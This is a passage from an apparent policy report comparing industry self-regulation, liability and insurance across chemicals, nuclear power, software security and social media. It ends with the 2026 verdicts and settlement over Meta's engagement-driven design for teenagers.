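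The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on preventing pollution, running plants safely, preparing for emergencies and talking to people who lived nearby. For years, the companies assessed their own compliance. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, could expel a member that broke the rules. The National Commission cites research suggesting that informal pressure mattered more, with executives from leading firms using industry meetings to press weaker performers to comply.

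In 1986, Congress passed a law requiring factories to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the government published the figures. Researchers could then check the results of Responsible Care independently by comparing its members with other chemical companies.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed more than 3,000 chemical plants up to 1996. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation scheme, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without real penalties attracts companies that want a better reputation without doing much to earn it.

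Dirty plants might differ from clean ones in other ways that slow their progress, so Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) used a statistical method that accounts for firms' decisions to join. The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members were on average roughly four years behind.

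The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Such a large effect is surprising for a voluntary code. The estimate also depends on how well the method accounted for firms' reasons for joining, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

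The two results can both be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, kills its workers and makes the news, which embarrasses every other chemical company. Most toxic releases do none of these things. Members therefore had good reason to prevent accidents, and the code may have helped them do so, but they had less reason to cut pollution that mainly harmed other people.

In the mid-2000s the American association made members, which had previously assessed themselves, hire independent auditors to certify that they were following the scheme. However, the auditors certify a company's system for managing safety and pollution, and a company can have an orderly system without having a particularly clean plant. The three studies cover earlier years, so they can't show whether certification helped.

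### Why the nuclear scheme was stronger

Both industries had a reputation to protect after a disaster, so a shared reputation alone can't explain the difference. But INPO had only 26 member companies in 2011, few enough for their chief executives to sit in one room and hear whose plant was worst. Responsible Care had well over a hundred American members, enough for the slowest to go unnoticed, and many more chemical firms never joined.

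Ellis adds that nuclear companies used nearly identical technology, had few secrets from each other and mostly sold electricity in different regions. They lost little by letting another company's engineers spend two weeks in a plant. Chemical companies, by contrast, often compete directly and guard their processes closely. Commercial secrecy is also an obstacle for the joint bodies that AI companies have formed.

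Nuclear companies also faced harsher penalties than chemical makers. A nuclear company that defied INPO risked losing its insurance, and INPO could take its findings to a regulator with the power to close the plant. A chemical company expelled from Responsible Care could keep making chemicals, and the association would lose the company's dues.

The oil industry had a similar problem. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's safety standards and lobbied for it in Washington. An industry representative told the National Commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The government then copied many of the institute's standards into its own rules. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in US waters as in European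 ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission urged the industry to create a safety body independent of the institute, but the one the industry set up in 2011 was part of the institute.

### Mostly changes in operation

INPO came too late to influence the basic design of American reactors. By Ellis's count, companies had already ordered 237 between 1965 and 1978, though they later cancelled many. The industry's original *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed to improve how companies ran their plants. INPO helped improve control-room design, and the NRC made companies add better instruments, but the reactors stayed much the same.

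Even after the near-disaster, Davis-Besse replaced its corroded lid with one whose tubes were made of the same crack-prone alloy. The replacement was an unused lid from a cancelled plant, and its tubes had cracked by 2010. FirstEnergy then installed a lid with tubes of a more resistant alloy, which manufacturers had been using for years.

The safest design for the Bhopal plant would have kept little or no methyl isocyanate on site. The chemical was only an ingredient, and a plant could make it in small amounts and use it immediately. DuPont switched to this method at a Texas plant soon after the disaster. But a plant in Institute, West Virginia, which Union Carbide owned at the time of the disaster, went on storing the chemical under later owners. In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris near a tank of methyl isocyanate. The owner, Bayer, gave up the chemical in 2011,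 after federal investigators criticized the plant and local residents sued.

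## Software security: an industry with little liability

Software makers have spent decades selling products with flaws that let attackers in, and they have rarely paid for the damage. Yet safer designs should spread faster in software than in almost any other industry, because a software company can send every customer a corrected product overnight, while a chemical company may have to rebuild a plant to remove a hazard.

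### Why software makers seldom pay

Customers usually have to accept a licence that limits what the maker owes them. In 1993 a construction company, M.A. Mortenson, used bidding software with a bug and submitted a bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline, which made the software, already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court still upheld the licence, which limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software.

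Contracts can also limit liability for much larger losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines says this cost it more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike says their contract limits its liability to a few million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such limits often do not cover.

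People can sometimes avoid a contract's limits by suing for negligence, but US courts generally don't allow this when the loss is purely financial. A driver burned by a badly placed fuel tank can sue the carmaker, but a shop that loses a week's sales because its software failed usually has only its contract to rely on. Following industry custom would not necessarily protect a software maker from a negligence claim. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner careless for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats had one. But a victim has to overcome the licence's limits and the rule on financial loss before a court considers what reasonable care would have been.

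Many victims of insecure software never bought it. Attackers take over badly protected computers and use them to send spam or flood other people's websites with traffic. *Information Security Economics* cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a person might spend $20 to stop a virus from wrecking their hard disk, but is less likely to spend it to protect a wealthy company's website. The harm can greatly exceed the criminals' profit. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) reports that Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010, earned its operators about $3.5 million and cost everyone else roughly a hundred times as much.

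### Why insecure products win

In 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity came at least as much from bad incentives as from a lack of technical knowledge. Cash machines were one example. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

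Software has strong network effects, meaning a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. People chose Windows because it had the most applications, and developers wrote for it because it had the most users. Switching later is expensive, so an early lead can produce lock-in, as it did for light-water reactors. Strict security would also have made work harder for the developers Microsoft needed to attract. Anderson concluded that it was perfectly rational to ship a product quickly and fix it by the third version.

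The incentive to ship early can outweigh even full liability. Suppose that a three-month delay would prevent $50 million of harm to customers but give a competitor a 20% chance of taking a market worth $1 billion in profit. The delay would cost the maker $200 million on average, so it ships at once. It would do the same under full liability, because waiting would save it only $50 million. Most of the $200 million would go to the competitor rather than be lost, so the delay could still be worthwhile for society.

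Buyers can't correct this if they can't tell which products are secure. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. At first, buyers will pay the average value, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends more on security can't charge more if customers don't believe its product is more secure.

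Independent certification might help, but under the main international scheme the software maker chose and paid the evaluator. Anderson pointed out that makers would look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Steamboat owners had paid their own inspectors under the 1838 law, with similar results.

Anderson also explained why fixing bugs one by one favours attackers. Suppose a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from the other figures and overstate the defender's chances.) A change of design can do more, because one improvement to programmers' tools may remove thousands of similar bugs.

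*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) still makes this argument, describing software makers who care about speed and customers who care about price. However, Microsoft, Anderson's main example, changed its priorities within months of his paper's publication.

### Microsoft's security push

In the summer and autumn of 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda attacked Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's program for running websites. Worms spread between computers without anybody's help. Gartner, a company that advises businesses on technology, told those hit by both worms to look immediately at alternatives such as the free program Apache. Gartner complained that IIS needed a security fix almost every week, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001).

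Microsoft had tended to say that its products attracted more attacks because they were more popular, but by November 2001 it was admitting that it had more work to do, according to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001). In a memo on 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The Register, which published the memo, suspected a public relations exercise. It noted that Gates's example of good work, a change to the email program Outlook, had come only after years of embarrassment.

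In response to the memo, Microsoft sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming, and work on the next server version of Windows nearly stopped (Redmond Channel Partner, *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*, 2003). The company then turned this one-off effort into a standard process, described in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005). Designers had to work out what an attacker might want and how the attacker could reach it. Automated tools searched the code for common mistakes, and testers fed programs malformed data to see if they failed. A separate security team reviewed each product before release.

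Some of the changes protected customers without their having to do anything. Microsoft switched off features that most people didn't need, so attackers could exploit flaws in them only if the customer had turned them on. A new version of its compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the computer, added checks against buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, too much data spills into neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take control.

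The company measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it issued with fixes. The figures below come from Microsoft, and those for Windows include only bulletins rated critical or important:

| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, a database | 15 months before and after a major update | 13 | 3 |
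| Exchange 2000, an email server | 21 months before and after a major update | 7 | 1 |

These are Microsoft's own counts, and they vary. A later count put the first-year fall for Windows at 63%, whereas the table implies 78%. The database and email figures might have improved anyway, since one of Anderson's students found that software tends to become more secure with age as people fix its bugs. The Windows comparison largely avoids this problem because both versions were new. Lipner and Howard thought it too early for firm conclusions. But IIS improved markedly. It had needed fixes almost weekly, and the new version needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default.

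The improvement took years to reach most customers. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that older systems would outnumber Windows Server 2003 for several years, and Microsoft issued two critical bulletins for existing software the night before the new version's launch. That August, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Windows Server 2003 also contained, so the training and reviews had missed it.

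The threat of losing customers explains the push better than liability does, because Microsoft's licences protected it from most claims. Michael Howard, who helped lead the work, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to reconsider IIS. Companies that ran web servers had technical staff, paid for the constant repairs themselves and could switch to Apache, so they were much better placed than most buyers to abandon an insecure product. Engineers inside Microsoft had also been working on security before the worms, so Gates had a programme ready to expand.

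Microsoft's security push is consistent with Anderson's theory, which predicts that companies will neglect security while they are fighting for a market. Microsoft had already won the personal computer market, so it could delay a product to make it more secure. The change in priorities was not permanent. In 2024 a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, after hackers linked to China had read American officials' email.

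### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurers had another chance to repeat their success with boilers. In 2002 California passed a law that required companies to tell people when somebody stole their personal data. Other states followed, victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the costs. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market for this insurance. The department hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, and charge less to companies that used them.

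Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this hardly happened. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old claims a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

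Insurers also struggled to judge how careful each customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully say that it requires a second proof of identity at login and still have overlooked some old accounts. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same two authors, adds that insurers avoided more thorough checks for fear of losing business to competitors. Insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

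Lawyers made it harder to learn from attacks. After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the investigators, because this can keep the findings out of any later lawsuit. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. Lawyers also refused to give insurers written details of the breach. Insurers had encouraged companies to involve lawyers early to reduce legal costs, and this helped cut them off from information they needed to price the risk. In aviation, by contrast, pilots were promised limited immunity for reporting their mistakes.

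Trout reads the record more favourably. Insurers judge their pricing by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, and usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. Trout attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, when millions of people worked from home on poorly protected computers. Ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. However, part of the ransomware surge came in 2019, before the pandemic, and exclusions for the worst events also kept losses down.

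Insurers can price well overall without making anyone more careful. Suppose an insurer charges every customer $100,000 a year. Half are careful and cost it $20,000 each in claims, and the other half are careless and cost it $80,000 each. Its loss ratio is 50%, exactly on target, but a careless customer would save nothing on its premium by becoming careful. Trout concedes that the overall figures provide little evidence of how well insurers price individual customers.

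Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers have since improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they broadly agree on a few protections to require of every customer, including a second proof of identity. Even crude premiums rise as a company does more business, so they discourage some risky activity. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers often require such protections, but say insurers lack good evidence about which ones work best.

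Most of this concerns the companies that use software, not those that write it. A hospital that adds a second login step is using someone else's product more carefully. Car insurers also cover users, but their crash ratings pushed carmakers to change designs. Cyber insurers have not had a similar effect on software, so their record is weak evidence about what would happen if an insurer covered the maker directly and could inspect its product.

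### Europe makes software a product

The European Union has decided to put more responsibility on makers. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, and a licence can't remove the right to compensation. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

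Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A maker can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when sold if the harm came from a later update, or from the lack of a security update it could have supplied. The maker also remains responsible for what an AI system learns to do after the sale, as long as it controls the system.

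The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or business property. If a hacker uses an unpatched flaw to overheat a smart heater and burns down a house, the owner can claim for the house. An airline that loses $500 million because its computers crash can't claim under the directive. Makers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country removes that defence.

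The Cyber Resilience Act deals with many of the products and losses that the directive leaves out. It regulates most software and connected devices sold in the EU, although cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The design requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and makers that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

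A company designing a smart heater for sale in 2028 will therefore need to plan for security from the start. It can't sell the heater with a flaw that it knows attackers could exploit. The default settings must be secure, and the heater must be able to receive security updates, which should normally install automatically. The company has to provide these updates for at least five years, unless people would expect to use the heater for less time. It must also keep a list of the heater's software components so it can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Makers of most products may assess their own compliance, but products that matter more to security, such as firewalls, face stricter checks.

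The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The directive needs a national law in each country, and governments have until 9 December 2026 to pass one. They have moved at different speeds, and Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't rely directly on the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The EU has also abandoned a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when the claim depends on carelessness, a decision Kierans and colleagues date to early 2025.

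Both laws treat volunteers differently from companies. Much commercial software contains open-source code, which anyone may copy and change, and unpaid programmers wrote much of that code. Making them liable would probably achieve little, because they have no revenue to pay damages with and could stop contributing, as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. The directive and the Act therefore exempt open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties under the Act, such as having a security policy, and do not face its fines. A company that builds a volunteer's code into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product. If the company finds a flaw in that code, it must tell the code's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

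## Social media: feeds built for engagement and the lawsuits over them

The lawsuits against social media companies concern features that work as intended, whereas security flaws are mistakes. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts for as long as someone keeps swiping, and autoplay starts the next video before they have chosen to watch it. Both keep people on the app, where they see more advertisements. Customers punished Microsoft for insecure web servers, but social media companies may earn more from the designs that plaintiffs call dangerous.

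### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens Facebook, the app can choose from hundreds or thousands of recent posts. For each one, a statistical model predicts how likely this person is to like it, share it or comment on it, based on what they and similar people did with earlier posts. The company decides how much each action counts, and the app adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

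Each *p* is the predicted chance of one action, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, a method called engagement ranking.

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking weights to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing internal documents, that a like counted for 1 point, a simple reshare for 5 and a substantial comment for 30, with adjustments for how the people were connected. Ignoring those adjustments, suppose a reader has a 40% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of resharing it and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment. The photo scores 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.75. For a post insulting a politician, the chances are 10%, 4% and 5%, so it scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.8. The insult ranks higher, although the reader is four times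 as likely to like the photo. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, if the model learns that people comment on posts of that kind.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, got about 98% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising. Users pay nothing, so they can't reward a better feed by paying more. They can leave, but their friends are on the old app, which is the same network effect that protected Windows. Advertisers do pay, and in July 2020 more than 1,000 of them boycotted Facebook over hate speech. The company's revenue for July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because millions of small businesses kept buying ads.

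### What Facebook learned from its 2018 change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve people's well-being, since research suggested that talking with friends was better for them than passively watching videos. The internal documents also show a commercial reason. Comments and other interactions had been falling during 2017, and employees worried that people might eventually stop using the site.

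Political parties and publishers soon adapted to the new weights. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%, and that its staff attributed the change to the new ranking. Other researchers at the company found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. One proposed fix was to stop boosting posts predicted to be reshared in long chains. Facebook did this for posts about health and civic matters. According to an employee's notes of an April 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test a broader version but would not adopt it if it significantly reduced interactions.

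Another fix barely affected how much people used Facebook. The Washington Post reported that Facebook at first counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, and that its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting many angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. The company could have made the feed safer years earlier, but it did not know that usage would not fall until it tried.

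Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied these documents to expose the company, so they may not be a fair sample, but they are still good evidence of what some employees knew. They also had legal consequences. According to the Free Speech Center, the states' investigation of Meta followed the 2021 newspaper reports.

### Experiments on ranking

Outside researchers have tested whether engagement ranking makes feeds more hostile. Smitha Milli and colleagues studied about 800 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had put at the top of each person's feed and the tweets that would have been there in chronological order, then asked participants questions about both sets.

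Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political tweets. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, with the drawback that people saw less from the other side.

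In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues published the largest experiment on removing the ranking from feeds. With Meta's cooperation, they gave randomly chosen users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, including the comparison groups. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, which shows how valuable the ranking is to the company. They saw about half as much uncivil content, but about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

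This result doesn't contradict the Twitter study, which measured what people saw, not what they came to believe. Three months is a short time to change anyone's politics, and the participants' friends still had ranked feeds. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than usual.

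Two later experiments did find effects on attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that turning on X's ranked feed for seven weeks shifted users' opinions to the right, while turning it off had no comparable effect. One reason may be that people who start using the ranked feed follow new accounts, and still see those accounts' posts after they switch back. That would help explain why the 2020 experiment, which only took ranking away, found so little.

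In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tested whether social media's problems would appear even without algorithms that predict engagement. They built a simple network of 500 simulated users, each controlled by a language model with a profile based on US survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another, but no algorithm predicted what would engage each user. The network still split into partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more extreme users had more influence. The researchers tried six remedies, such as hiding follower counts, but these helped only modestly at best. One of these, a chronological feed, spread attention more evenly but made extreme posts more prominent.

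Language models train on a lot of internet text, so the simulated users may have imitated habits that real people learned on ranked platforms. The study is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave on a network that had never had engagement ranking. But it offers a plausible reason why removing the ranking has helped less than hoped. Reposting and following also help select which posts people see, and people tend to repost what provokes them.

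Together, these experiments suggest that the advertising incentive makes feeds angrier, but is only one cause of the anger. They also suggest that engineers don't yet have an obviously better feed. Carmakers in the 1960s had a collapsible steering column that worked, whereas the simplest alternative to engagement ranking has serious faults too.

### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

Most of the lawsuits concern teenagers, and the research on how social media affects them is even more disputed. The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to 29% in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were the main cause. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for such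 large effects and mostly found small, mixed or no associations.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Even some of this very weak association may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. But the figure covers all kinds of technology and averages over all the adolescents, so serious harm to a small group might barely affect it.

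Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that gained access with changes at other colleges over the same period. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does, and attributed this mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had no engagement-ranked feed at the time, so the study is evidence that social media can harm people, but not that ranking or infinite scroll does.

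Evidence about sleep is more consistent. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, reports on an October paper by Lauren Hale and colleagues, in which young people fell asleep over an hour later and lost more than 20 minutes of sleep after using their phones more than they usually did. Because the study compared people with themselves, the result can't be explained by heavy users being poor sleepers in general, though someone who can't sleep may also pick up a phone.

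Meta's own research plays a large part in the dispute. Its researchers wrote in a 2019 internal slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Surveys that ask people what an app does to them can't establish whether it caused their problems, but they can show that the company had a warning, which matters in a negligence case.

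Scientists study whether social media explains a national trend, but a jury decides only whether a company's carelessness substantially contributed to one person's injuries. A plaintiff can therefore win even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero.

### Section 230 and the speed filter

For most of their history, American social media companies rarely had to worry about juries. In 1991 a court found that the online service CompuServe was not liable for defamation in material it had not reviewed. In 1995 another court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company could therefore increase its liability by trying to remove harmful posts. Congress ended this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what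 its users post.

Courts read Section 230 broadly. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the law protected Facebook even from claims that its algorithms had recommended posts by the armed group Hamas. For such claims, Section 230 has the same effect on incentives as a liability cap of zero.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the court found a limit to the immunity. Snapchat had a filter that let users put their current speed on a photo or video. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car reached 123 miles per hour and then hit a tree. One of them had opened the app shortly before. Two families sued Snap, saying that many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew or should have known this.

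A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the appeals court revived it because the families were suing over Snap's decision to combine a speedometer with an app full of rewards. A manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from publishing, and the claim did not require Snap to remove or edit anyone's post. The court did not decide whether the speed filter caused the crash. Snap removed the filter six weeks after the ruling, saying that hardly anyone used it. Until then, the company had relied mainly on a warning not to use Snapchat while driving, and the lawsuit probably helped push it to change the design.

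Infinite scroll is a harder case than the speed filter, because people scroll to see what other users have posted. The companies can argue that a feed of blank posts would hook nobody, so the complaint must be about content. Plaintiffs reply that the companies chose how to deliver the posts and knew what that did to children. They followed the approach in *Lemmon* and focused on features. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that, during a five-week trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, the defendants repeatedly objected that the questions were straying into content. The states similarly sued over Meta's design, business practices and alleged misstatements rather than users' posts (Fortune, 2026).

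### Design changes before the verdicts

Regulators had already achieved some changes without a trial. Britain's data protection regulator wrote a children's code with 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. By September 2021, these services had to set privacy to high by default and avoid designs that nudge children into giving up their data. Serious breaches of the underlying law could cost a company 4% of its worldwide turnover.

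Steve Wood (2024), in *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives*, counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017 to protect children. A third of them, 42, came in 2021. That summer, Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening, and YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17.

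The timing suggests that the code mattered, but the companies were also under pressure from the US Congress and similar European rules. Many of the changes applied worldwide, so there is no group of unaffected countries to compare against. Wood had also been a deputy head of the British regulator. The count treats a minor new setting and a major redesign as one change each, and because it measures only what companies announced, it can't show whether children became safer.

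In 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically put under-18s into stricter settings. By then most US states had sued Meta, so fear of liability may have contributed, though Congress was also considering new laws. Announced protections do not always work. In 2025 a group including Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and reported that about two-thirds were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading.

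### The verdicts of 2026

Juries reached the first two verdicts on consecutive days. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman known in court as KGM (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

KGM, the 20-year-old plaintiff, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. Meta says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC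 News.

The $6 million award in the Los Angeles case was trivial for these companies, but the case was a test of what thousands of similar pending lawsuits might be worth. Two thousand verdicts of that size would cost $12 billion, so the case put much more pressure on the companies than the award alone would have.

In a second stage of the New Mexico case, which dealt with remedies, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta in August to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people (Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). That brought the total to $942 million. Stocktonia, a local news site in California, reports that the judge also limited minors to 90 hours' use a month, or about three hours a day. This limit requires Meta to change its product, which damages alone would not do.

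### What Meta agreed to change

On 18 August another trial opened in Oakland, on claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). The judge approved the main agreement the same day, which started a six-month period for the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026).

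Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describe the terms for users under 18:

| Feature | What the settlement requires | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the apps | Two hours a day, for Facebook and Instagram combined | A parent |
| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
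| Notifications | Mostly muted in school hours and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | On by default |
| Counts of likes | Hidden | On by default |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Removed | Nobody |
| Personalized feed | Stays on, but Meta must offer one that is not personalized | The teenager, or a parent |
| Autoplay | Stays on, but Meta must let users turn it off | The teenager, or a parent |

Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Within a year Meta must be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy, because none of the protections work for a 14-year-old the app classifies as an adult. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and data and can report concerns to the states. But most of the auditor's recommendations are not binding, and the public will see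 only summaries.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the settlement barely changes how the feed is ranked and does not mention infinite scroll. The settlement mostly limits how long teenagers can use the product, and changes little about what happens during those two hours. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation criticizes it for the same reason in *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial*. The group wanted Meta to change the engagement-driven design by default.

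Defaults matter because few people change them. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* cites internal Meta data showing that under 2% of young users adopted some safety tools, and that fewer than 1% in the United States had parental supervision. A safety setting that teenagers must find and switch on relies on the user to take care, as the optional seat belts of 1956 did. YouTube had turned off autoplay by default for teenagers five years earlier, so Meta almost certainly had the engineering knowledge to do the same.

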